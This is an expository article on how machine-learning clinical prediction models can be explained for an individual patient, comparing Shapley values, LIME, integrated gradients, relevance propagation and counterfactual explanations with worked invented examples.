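# Explaining a machine-learning recommendation for one patient when the system weighs very broad patient data

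## What it takes to explain a recommendation for one patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate, for instance, the chance that a cancer will come back within five years. Doctors use such estimates to decide whom to treat and how aggressively. Older models need only a handful of facts. Machine-learning models, which a computer fits to the records of past patients, can use hundreds or thousands, and some recent ones use most of what a health system has on file about a person.

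When advice rests on such a model, the patient or doctor may want to know why the model recommended what it did, and the law increasingly calls for someone to be able to explain this. A useful answer depends on knowing which facts the model used and how much each counted. This is usually easy to work out for the disease, its stage and the patient's age, but hard for the rest of the record, largely because it contains so many facts and most have only a small effect.

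### Treatment by general descriptors

Medicine groups patients by a few general descriptors: the disease, its stage (for a cancer, how far it has grown and spread), age, and perhaps general fitness. Clinical guidelines, in which expert panels set out the recommended treatment for a condition, assign treatments to these groups. This practice follows from the kind of evidence available. A randomised trial measures the average effect of a treatment over everyone who took part, and *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* points out that guidelines and everyday treatment choices rest mainly on those averages.

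*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of software that proposes cancer treatments. The simplest programs only follow a guideline's decision tree, and with one exception they agreed closely with tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide how to treat individual cancer patients. A program for prostate cancer recommended the board's choice in 94% of 1,873 cases and listed it as an option in another 5%. This agreement doesn't prove that the treatment was the best one, since the boards work from much the same guidelines. The disagreements are more informative. In a study of colorectal cancer, the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the disputed cases. In other studies, the boards' reasons for disagreeing included a place in a clinical trial, other illnesses,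 age and details of the tumour.

*Treatment recommendations within the leeway of clinical guidelines* (Otte, Salloch and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 14 German oncologists about an invented patient, a 64-year-old man with inoperable pancreatic cancer, heart disease and a chronic lung disease. Most of them chose either an aggressive drug combination or a milder single drug. One oncologist who favoured the aggressive treatment thought him relatively young. Another, who favoured the milder one, called him "not the youngest" and complained that "guidelines often refer to a standard patient" whom doctors do not actually meet. Fourteen interviews about one case cannot show how common either view is, but they do show that even age had no fixed weight, because each doctor judged it in light of everything else about the patient.

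Clinical guidelines cover little of that "everything else". *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 guidelines from NICE, the body that issues national guidelines in the UK. All but one gave some advice on patients who also have another condition, but together they mentioned only 259 (7%) of 3,859 possible pairings between a guideline's own condition and a condition in a different organ system. Many of those pairings probably need no special advice, so the gap is likely smaller than the 7% suggests. But more than half of people over 65 in the UK have two or more long-term conditions, and none of the guidelines had a section on adapting care for them. *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* reports that the trials behind guidelines often leave out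 older people and people with other illnesses, which partly explains the gap.

### What a broad record adds

A hospital's file on the man with pancreatic cancer would contain many facts that no guideline mentions. *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts cancer patients' survival from files like his. A neural network is a machine-learning model that passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums. This one takes 350 characteristics, or recorded facts about a patient, as input. The data came from 15,726 patients at University Hospital Essen in Germany.

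| Kind of characteristic | Number |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 71 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 68 |
| Type of cancer | 60 |
| Earlier procedures and operations | 50 |
| Cancer drugs | 48 |
| Pathology, including tumour mutations | 22 |
| Body measurements, mostly from CT scans | 9 |
| Sites of metastasis | 9 |
| Vital signs | 5 |
| Stage | 3 |
| Age and sex | 2 |
| Smoking | 2 |
| General fitness score | 1 |

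The type of cancer takes up 60 entries only because the network needs a separate yes-or-no entry for each type. Disease, stage and age come to five facts about a patient, and the other 286 entries hold the rest of the patient's data.

The broader patient data seem to be worth having. Keyl and colleagues compared the network with stage alone on the concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner (0.5 is no better than chance). The network scored 0.75 and stage 0.56. The comparison probably understates the value of stage a little, because most of the patients whose metastatic status was on file already had metastases, and stage can't do much to distinguish between patients at the same stage.

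By current standards, 350 characteristics is not many, and other systems also use data that does not come as a list of named facts. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model for endometrial cancer that combines stage with microscope images of the tumour, whose individual pixels have no clinical names. Stanford's *VISTA Architect* (2026), a system for preparing tumour boards, uses clinical notes, genomic data and information about scans. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, also use several kinds of data at once, on the scale of a whole healthcare system.

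The Comet models go furthest in doing away with the list of characteristics, since nobody picks any out in advance. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained them on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients, using data held by the American records company Epic. The input is the patient's record as a sequence of diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, procedures and stretches of time. The model generates many possible continuations of the record, and the predicted risk of a stroke, for example, is the share of continuations that contain one. It is unclear what would count as one characteristic here. It could be a blood test from 2014, or the fact that the test came before a certain drug.

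### An invented case with three characteristics

The basic difficulty already appears in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient's cancer will return within five years if she has no further treatment. It uses three characteristics, one of them raised C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation):

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.8 (stage III) + 0.5 (over 65) + 0.7 (raised CRP)

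Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, on a scale where effects can be added together. A log-odds value x corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The model learned the weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 from past patients, and it adds each one only if the patient has that characteristic. A patient with none of the three has log-odds of −3.0 and a risk of 4.7%. The hospital's rule is to advise chemotherapy when the risk is above 20%.

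| Characteristics present | Log-odds | Risk | Chemotherapy advised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III, over 65, raised CRP | −1.0 | 26.9% | Yes |
| Stage III, over 65 | −1.7 | 15.4% | No |
| Stage III, raised CRP | −1.5 | 18.2% | No |
| Over 65, raised CRP | −1.8 | 14.2% | No |

A patient with all three asks why she should have chemotherapy, and her doctor answers, "Because of your stage and age." This is true, since both raised her risk. But the answer describes a second patient equally well, one with the same stage and age and a normal CRP, who gets the opposite advice. The doctor's answer leaves out the CRP, which is why the two patients got different advice.

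"Because of your CRP" would also be only a partial answer. The 20% risk threshold corresponds to log-odds of about −1.39, and the patient exceeds it by 0.39. Each of her three characteristics adds more than that, so removing any one of them changes the advice, as the last three rows of the table show.

If we replace the CRP with seventy minor characteristics that each add 0.01, the sum is the same and the risk is still 26.9%. Removing any one of them lowers the risk to 26.7%, which doesn't change the advice, but removing all seventy lowers it to 15.4% and reverses the advice. Stage and age are now the only reasons large enough to name, but they aren't enough to produce the recommendation. The rest of the reason is spread over seventy characteristics, none of which matters by itself. A broad record routinely produces something like this, except that the effects are unequal and usually don't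 just add up.

A characteristic's contribution is the share of one patient's prediction attributed to it. Anyone can read the contributions off the formula of the three-characteristic model, but not off a neural network, because the inputs mix in every layer and the effect of one characteristic may depend on the value of another (an interaction). Researchers therefore estimate the contributions afterwards with a separate method. One common family of methods uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among those who produced it.

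Contributions also differ from patient to patient. A global explanation describes what matters to a model across many patients, and a local explanation describes what mattered for one of them. Keyl and colleagues found that CRP was the most important characteristic for predicted survival across all their patients. Yet they also show a patient whose raised CRP did not worsen the network's survival prediction. They suggest this was possibly because the patient had a high platelet count and low blood urea nitrogen. A doctor who used the global ranking to explain this patient's prediction would have been wrong.

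### From prediction to recommendation

Getting from a predicted outcome to a recommended action requires a rule, such as the 20% threshold in the invented case. American heart medicine routinely uses such thresholds. Khan and Eaton summarise the 2026 guideline on cholesterol in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Under the guideline, a doctor enters a patient's data into a set of equations called PREVENT to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment if the risk is 5% or more, and describes treatment as reasonable after a discussion with the patient if the risk is from 3% to 5%.

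The choice of threshold is a value judgement, and *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* explains how to work out that judgement from the threshold itself. For a patient exactly at the threshold, treating and not treating must be equally good. At a threshold of 20%, a one-in-five chance of treating someone who needs it balances a four-in-five chance of treating someone who does not. Needless treatment therefore counts as a quarter as bad as needed treatment is good (0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.25). A patient who considers needless chemotherapy worse than that has a reason to decline it, even if she accepts the prediction.

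Any risk threshold for treatment also assumes that the patients at highest risk are the ones to treat or, in some settings, the ones to spare from treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can harm patients, using a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. A doctor might conclude that these patients won't live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctor has withheld it from the patients it would have helped most. Checking the model's accuracy will not expose the error, because without radiotherapy these patients die even sooner, which fits the model's prediction. The problem is that a model of this kind estimates what happens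 if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the past, while a new recommendation changes how doctors treat them.

The alternative is to predict the outcome under each treatment and compare. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* does this for a kidney disease, and shows for a sample of patients how the estimate moves from the drug's average benefit to the individual benefit as the most important characteristics are added in turn. The explanation then has to account for the difference between the predictions. If a patient's age raises her risk by the same amount with and without the drug, age can be the largest factor in both predictions and still have no bearing on which treatment is better for her. Few models compare treatments in this way, at least for drug treatment of breast cancer before surgery. *Beyond pCR Prediction* reviews response models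 in that field and found that all of them predict the result of a given treatment rather than compare treatments for a patient.

### What an explanation must contain

An adequate explanation of a recommendation for one patient has six parts: the characteristics the model used, their values for this patient, how much each characteristic counted, the reference patient, the decision rule and the version of the model. Each part is included because leaving it out makes a particular mistake hard to catch.

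The list of characteristics lets a doctor see what the model left out. Even a descriptor as general as metastatic status may be missing. In the Essen data, it was usable for only 7,965 of the 15,726 patients. The list also helps doctors avoid counting a factor twice. Khan and Eaton advise doctors to start from the PREVENT result and then allow for factors outside the equations, such as family history and a high-sensitivity CRP test. That is sound for PREVENT, which does not include CRP, but a doctor who did the same with the invented model above would count CRP twice, because that model already includes it.

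Checking the patient's values can reveal a wrong entry. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples, or the patient had a chest infection on the day of the test, and her usual CRP is normal. Her risk is then 15.4%, and the advice should have been the opposite. The patient needs to see the entries because she is often the best person to notice a mistake, particularly an old diagnosis that a doctor suspected and later ruled out but never deleted from the file.

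Nobody will check all of the hundreds of entries, so it is important to know which ones counted. The contributions also reveal odd dependencies. In the Essen network, a recorded diagnosis of gastritis counted in a patient's favour, although inflammation of the stomach does not help anyone survive cancer. Keyl and colleagues suspect that this reflects record-keeping, since a note about gastritis may have suggested that the patient had no acute, life-threatening problem. A doctor who sees that contribution can discount it. For models that combine several sources, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, want the explanation to give each source's share first, so that a doctor knows whether the notes or the vital signs dominated before looking at single items.

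People easily forget that a contribution is always a difference from a reference patient. Compared with a patient who has none of the three characteristics, the contributions in the invented case are 0.8 for stage, 0.5 for age and 0.7 for CRP, so stage comes first. The ranking changes if the reference is the average patient of a clinic where 60% have stage III disease, 70% are over 65 and 20% have raised CRP. That average patient's contributions are 0.48 for stage, 0.35 for age and 0.14 for CRP. Subtracting them leaves our patient with 0.32, 0.15 and 0.56, so CRP comes first. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which reference patient was used can't tell what "most important" means.

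The decision rule shows how close the recommendation was to changing. If the threshold is 20%, correcting one value can reverse the advice for a patient with an estimated risk of 26.9%, but probably not for one at 60%. The rule also distinguishes disagreement with the risk estimate from disagreement with the threshold, since a patient may accept one and reject the other. If the system compares treatments, the rule has to name them and the outcome used to compare them.

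The heart guideline shows how much a new version can change the advice for the same patient. The equations used before PREVENT overestimated present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. PREVENT dropped race as an input and added measures of metabolic health. "High risk" now begins at 10%, whereas it began at 20% under the 2018 guideline, according to *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation*. The net effect on statin eligibility depends on which people are counted. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that 41% of American adults without cardiovascular disease or current treatment qualify for at least a discussion of statins, up from 26% under the old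 rules, mostly because the new guideline also considers 30-year risk in people under 60. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, which follows a cohort of middle-aged and older people, finds a small reduction when doctors do not fully account for factors outside the equations. Explaining in 2027 why a doctor put a patient on a statin in 2025 requires the old equations and thresholds, because the current ones may not reproduce the original advice.

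## How a prediction is divided among a patient's characteristics

When a model's inputs interact, dividing a prediction among them requires a rule. The best-known rules are Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Two blood markers

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a serious complication from two yes-or-no characteristics, raised CRP and low platelets (the cells that help blood clot).

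| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither marker | 10% |
| Raised CRP only | 20% |
| Low platelets only | 12% |
| Both markers | 40% |

We use a patient with neither marker as the reference. A patient with both has a risk 30 points higher, and we want to know how much of that is due to CRP. We can start from the reference and add the markers one at a time. If CRP comes first, it adds 10 points and low platelets then add 20. If low platelets come first, they add 2 points and CRP then adds 28. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley rule averages each marker's contribution over both. CRP receives (10 + 28) / 2 = 19 points and low platelets receive (20 + 2) / 2 = 11, which add up to the 30.

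The same result comes from splitting the 30 points into parts. CRP alone accounts for 10 and low platelets alone for 2. The remaining 18 appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule divides them equally between the two markers by convention. A doctor who thinks that inflammation does the damage and low platelets merely permit it might want to give CRP all 18, which would also be consistent with the four predictions.

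In a second patient, with raised CRP and normal platelets, the same CRP value receives 10 points, compared with 19 in the first. A table of global weights can list only one number for CRP. If half the patients with raised CRP also have low platelets, the average contribution is 14.5 points, which is wrong for all of them.

In real patient records, the direction of one characteristic's contribution can depend on another characteristic. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, predicted falls among 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. They trained a large collection of decision trees on 58 characteristics and computed each characteristic's contribution for individual patients. Among low-risk patients, the contributions of a past stroke and of antipsychotic drugs each reversed direction at around age 65.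 The method flagged 221 possible interactions between characteristics. Adding them to a conventional statistical model raised its concordance index only from 0.805 to 0.811, so most of them are probably slight. But an interaction that barely improves overall accuracy can still matter a lot in explaining one patient's prediction, especially if it reverses the direction of a contribution.

### The Shapley formula

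For a model with n characteristics, let v(S) be the prediction when only the characteristics in the group S are known. The contribution of characteristic i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of characteristics in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the characteristics are added in random order. The second bracket is what i adds to the prediction once S is known. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the rule both as this weighted sum and as an average over random orders. With two characteristics, each group has a weight of one half, which gives the 19 and 11 points above.

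With three characteristics, the empty group and the group of two have a weight of 1/3 each, and the two groups of one have 1/6 each. In the invented chemotherapy case, the formula gives 8.8 percentage points to stage III, 7.7 to raised CRP and 5.6 to age. Apart from rounding, these add up to the difference between the patient's risk of 26.9% and the 4.7% risk of a patient with none of the three characteristics.

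On the log-odds scale, the same patient's contributions are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If stage III is a patient's only characteristic, it still contributes 0.8 on the log-odds scale but only 5.2 points of risk. An explanation has to state its scale because the choice affects comparisons between patients. Interactions can remain even on the log-odds scale. In the two-marker model, raised CRP adds 0.81 by itself and 1.59 when platelets are low.

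Whatever the scale, Shapley contributions always sum to the patient's prediction minus the reference prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(patient) − f(reference)

Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule in 1953, proved that it is the only one to meet four conditions:

- The contributions sum to the total.
- Two characteristics that always add the same amount receive the same contribution.
- A characteristic that never changes the prediction receives zero.
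- If a prediction is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

The proof resembles the splitting of the 30 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that any set of predictions breaks down into parts, each of which appears only when all the characteristics in a certain group are present. The first three conditions require each part to be split equally among the characteristics in its group, and the fourth lets us add up each characteristic's shares.

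In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several earlier explanation methods into this framework under the name SHAP. They showed that all these methods produce the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one number for each characteristic. They also proved that only the Shapley numbers both have the correct sum and ensure that a characteristic's contribution can't fall if the model changes so that the characteristic adds at least as much as before in every combination.

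The proofs do not define what it means for a characteristic to be unknown. Most models cannot take a record with a missing value, so the software has to fill one in. It can use the value from one fixed reference patient, average the prediction over many patients' values, or average only over patients who resemble this one in the characteristics already known. When characteristics are correlated, as laboratory values often are, the last two options give different contributions.

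For a model that adds up weighted inputs, averaging over many reference patients makes each input's contribution its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. This is how CRP came first in the chemotherapy case when the reference was the clinic's average patient. The reference can matter even more when inputs interact. If a hospital compares our patient, who has raised CRP and low platelets, with one who has raised CRP and normal platelets, there are only 20 points to explain, the difference between 40% and 20%. Low platelets receive all of them and CRP receives none, because the two patients don't differ in CRP.

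### The cost of exact contributions

An exact calculation requires a prediction for every possible group of known characteristics, and n characteristics form 2ⁿ groups. Two characteristics require four predictions, twenty require about a million, and thirty require more than a billion. For the 350 characteristics of the Essen cancer network, the number of predictions has 106 digits. If the software fills in the unknown characteristics from 100 reference patients and averages the results, each group takes 100 predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty characteristics.

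Beyond that, researchers mostly estimate the contributions. One way is to average over randomly drawn orders. Each order takes n + 1 predictions, so 1,000 orders for 350 characteristics take 351,000 predictions, which is feasible for a fast model. However, the error shrinks slowly. In the two-marker model, one random order gives CRP either 10 or 28 points. An average over 100 orders is typically off by 0.9 points, and reducing that to 0.09 takes 10,000 orders. A characteristic that adds the same amount in every order has no such error, but where interactions are common, the errors can be larger than the many small contributions being measured.

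Lundberg and Lee proposed another estimate, Kernel SHAP, which uses regression. The software draws a sample of groups of characteristics, obtains the model's prediction for each group, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Very small and very large groups count the most in the fit, because they show what a characteristic does almost by itself or when almost everything else is known. With ten characteristics, a group of one counts 70 times as much as a group of five. If the sample included every group, the result would be the exact Shapley values.

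Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate Shapley values quickly for models made of many trees. The values are exact, given the method's own way of filling in characteristics left out of a calculation. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of end points in each tree and the square of the trees' depth. For 500 trees with 64 end points each and a depth of six, the calculation takes roughly a million steps, even if the trees use hundreds of characteristics.

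The prediction can also be divided among groups of characteristics. The Essen inputs fall into 13 such groups, including laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, which have only 8,192 possible combinations. A doctor would then know exactly how much the laboratory results counted as a whole, but not which result was responsible.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction for one patient by fitting a simple model around that patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some characteristics switched off, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the predictions, and copies that more closely resemble the patient count more in the fit. The weights of that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and the explanation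 lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

For the two-marker patient only four copies are possible, counting the unaltered one. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is

risk = 5.5 + 19 (raised CRP) + 11 (low platelets)

The contributions match the Shapley values, but the fitted risk for this patient is 35.5%, while the model predicts 40%. If each altered marker halves a copy's importance, CRP receives 22 points and platelets 14, and the fitted risk is 38%. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the contributions approach 28 and 20 points. These are the amounts by which the risk falls when we remove one marker and keep the other, and together they exceed the patient's entire risk. These differences come only from the size of the neighbourhood, which is a setting in the software.

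With more characteristics, the software can try only a random sample of copies, and a different sample may give different contributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. But LIME is quick. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop.

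LIME keeps its explanations readable by limiting the number of characteristics in the fitted sum, but this works poorly for broad records. In the version of the chemotherapy case where seventy minor characteristics replace CRP, each adds 0.01 to the log-odds. A list of ten would contain stage, age and eight of the seventy, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and would leave out nearly all of the seventy's combined effect. A longer list is hardly better. Ribeiro and colleagues write that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of characteristics contribute significantly, even if they can see every weight.

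### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

A neural network allows a faster calculation, because software can quickly compute its gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. But the gradient at the patient's own values is a poor measure of how much an input contributed to the prediction. Suppose the predicted risk rises steeply with a laboratory value and then levels off. If a patient's value is far out on the flat part, changing it slightly does not affect the prediction, so the gradient is zero, even though the high value is the reason for the high predicted risk.

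Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by moving in a straight line from the reference patient x′ to the actual patient x and averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. To apply this to the two markers, we need a formula that also covers the values in between:

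risk = 10 + 10c + 2p + 18cp

In this formula, c and p are 0 when a marker is absent and 1 when it is present. At a fraction α of the way along the line, both equal α. The gradient is 10 + 18α for CRP and 2 + 18α for platelets, and these average 19 and 11 over the line. The contributions again sum to 30. In practice, calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line is enough, and each calculation covers all the inputs at once. The drawback is that the line passes through patients who don't exist, such as one with a value of 0.5 for a diabetes diagnosis.

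Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes divide a prediction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a prediction equal to the smaller of two inputs. A model might, for instance, predict how large a dose a patient can tolerate from whichever is worse, her kidney function or her liver function. Suppose both are 0 in the reference, and the patient has 1 for the kidneys and 3 for the liver. Integrated gradients give the whole contribution to the kidneys, because their value is the lower one all along the line from the reference to the patient. Shapley values give each organ half, because neither raises the prediction without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". Others later found counterexamples to their claims about the uniqueness of integrated gradients, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report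 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which gives new proofs based on other sets of conditions.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that works backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each one passed forward. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs.

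Suppose the output is 4, of which unit A supplied 3 and unit B supplied 1. Unit A had received 2 from CRP and 1 from platelets, so its share of 3 goes back as 2 to CRP and 1 to platelets. Unit B had received 3 from platelets and −1 from age, a total of 2, so its share of 1 goes back as 1.5 to platelets and −0.5 to age. The final contributions are 2 for CRP, 2.5 for platelets and −0.5 for age, which still sum to 4.

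The procedure takes a single pass, but it can produce very large contributions when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3.0 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the proportional rule assigns 30 times the unit's share to the first input and −29 times to the second. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the total. Bach and colleagues define the method only by requiring that the sum of the contributions stay the same from layer to layer, so they accept that different versions can give different contributions.

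### Different contributions for the same patient

The patient with both markers shows how far the answers can differ, even though every row of this table uses the same four predictions.

| Calculation | Raised CRP | Low platelets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with neither marker | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with neither marker | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| LIME, each altered marker halves a copy's importance | 22 | 14 | 36 |
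| Removing one marker at a time | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Shapley values, compared with raised CRP only | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real data to predict heart disease from 11 characteristics, then explained its prediction for one patient, number 22, with both SHAP and LIME. SHAP gave the type of chest pain −0.15, the largest contribution lowering the predicted risk. LIME gave it −0.02 and gave the largest such contribution, −0.13, to the absence of chest pain during exercise. In both explanations, the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised the predicted risk, by 0.14 in SHAP and 0.19 in LIME. This is one patient and a model that the researchers built only for demonstration, but broader comparisons also show disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a test of six methods on four tasks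 in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

### Explaining a choice between treatments

The same methods can explain the difference between two predictions, as a system that compares treatments must do. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) defines a treatment's effect on a patient as her outcome with it minus her outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so a model has to estimate the effect from other patients. The paper also distinguishes prognostic markers, which affect the outcome, from predictive markers, which affect how much the treatment changes it, and only the predictive markers are relevant to choosing a treatment.

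In the following invented case, doctors give a drug with serious side effects only if it lowers the risk of relapse by more than 10 percentage points.

| Patient | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patient | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Marker A only | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Marker B only | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Both markers | 52% | 38% | 14 points |

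Marker A adds 10 points of risk with or without the drug. Marker B adds 12 points without it and 2 with it. A patient with both markers who takes the drug has a 38% risk. A contributes 10 points of that risk and B only 2, so explaining the risk makes A look five times as important. But B adds 10 points to the drug's benefit and A adds none, so B is the only reason this patient should have the drug when the reference patient should not.

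Shapley values make the calculation easy because, by the fourth condition above, a characteristic's contribution to the difference between two predictions equals the difference between its contributions to each. The software can therefore explain both predictions and subtract, provided both explanations use the same reference patient and fill the gaps in the same way. Two LIME lists of ten characteristics may not contain the same ten, and then the subtraction can't be completed.

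*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) restates the Shapley conditions for treatment effects. A characteristic receives zero if it never modifies the effect, whatever else is known about the patient. The paper also shows that when outcomes are weighted and combined, the contributions combine with the same weights. If a patient counts one point of lasting nerve damage as half as bad as one point of relapse, each characteristic's contribution to her overall benefit is its contribution for relapse plus half its contribution for nerve damage.

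A marker's relevance to the treatment choice can depend on how we measure benefit. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk by a quarter. A patient at 20% drops to 15% and gains 5 percentage points, while a patient at 40% drops to 30% and gains 10. A marker that doubles the risk doesn't change the drug's relative effect, but it accounts for half of the second patient's gain in points. Doctors who weigh benefits against side effects usually need the gain in points, so a marker that is purely prognostic on the relative scale can still be a good reason to treat.

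Researchers already apply these methods to estimated treatment effects. *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data* (2024) applies Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values to save computing time, to effects estimated from electronic health records. *B-SLIM* (2026) avoids this approximation by using a model simple enough for an exact formula. The model's treatment effect is a weighted sum of characteristics and pairs of characteristics, and each member of a pair receives half of their interaction. B-SLIM reports a characteristic's own effect separately from its share of interactions. In the two-marker case, a doctor would see that 10 of CRP's 19 points are its own and the other 9 depend on low platelets.

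### Counterfactual explanations

A patient may care less about how the risk divides up than about what would have led to different advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that directly. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced another result. The software looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

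λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired prediction and d is the distance between the altered record and the real one. The software raises λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to y′. For the distance, the paper divides the change in each characteristic by how much that characteristic usually varies between people, and adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two things.

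In one of the paper's examples, a small neural network estimates diabetes risk from eight characteristics, with a target score of 0.5. The explanation for one woman was that she would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3 two hours after the test drink. The explanation for another woman involved changes to both her insulin and her glucose.

The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. In a model that predicts law students' grades, the software looked for changes that would give an average prediction to a student with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39. Using a plain squared distance, it changed the grade average to 1.5 and the test score to 38.4, while the scaled distance kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the test score to 34. The search can also produce impossible people, such as the students with fractional values for race in early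 runs.

In the chemotherapy case with three characteristics, changing any one of them reverses the advice, so there are three counterfactual explanations. The patient can't change her age, but she can ask for the CRP test to be repeated. Wachter and colleagues see checking the data for errors as an important use of such explanations. They don't claim that making the changes would change the real outcome. A drug that lowers CRP would lower this patient's predicted risk, but it might not affect whether her cancer returns.

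Counterfactual explanations are short even for a model with hundreds of inputs, but this can be because they leave out most of the record. With seventy minor characteristics in place of CRP, the smallest changes that reverse the advice are a different stage or a lower age. The seventy don't appear, although together they add nearly as much as stage and more than age. If we rule out changes to stage and age because the patient cannot make them, at least 39 of the seventy have to change, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 39. Wachter and colleagues warn that leaving a characteristic out of a counterfactual explanation is not evidence that it was irrelevant to the decision.

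## What theory shows such explanations cannot settle

More computing time reduces the random error in estimated contributions, but some difficulties remain even when the contributions are exact. Most of them arise because a contribution measures something narrower than what a doctor or patient wants to know.

### Characteristics that occur together

Suppose half of all patients have both marker A and marker B, and the other half have neither. A model uses only A, and predicts a risk of 30% with it and 10% without it. The average prediction is 20%, so the prediction for a patient with both markers is 10 percentage points above average, and an explanation must divide those points between the markers.

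When we know only one of the patient's two markers, the software can fill in the other from patients in general (the interventional form) or only from patients who have the same value for the known marker (the observational form).

| Known markers | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 30% | 30% |
| B only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the interventional form, A receives all 10 points and B receives none, because the model never uses B. In the observational form, B is as informative as A, since every patient with B also has A. Whichever marker is considered first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each marker 5.

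If someone asks which characteristics the model used, "only A" and "A and B equally" are both defensible answers, because both satisfy Shapley's four conditions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* lists several competing versions of the Shapley value.

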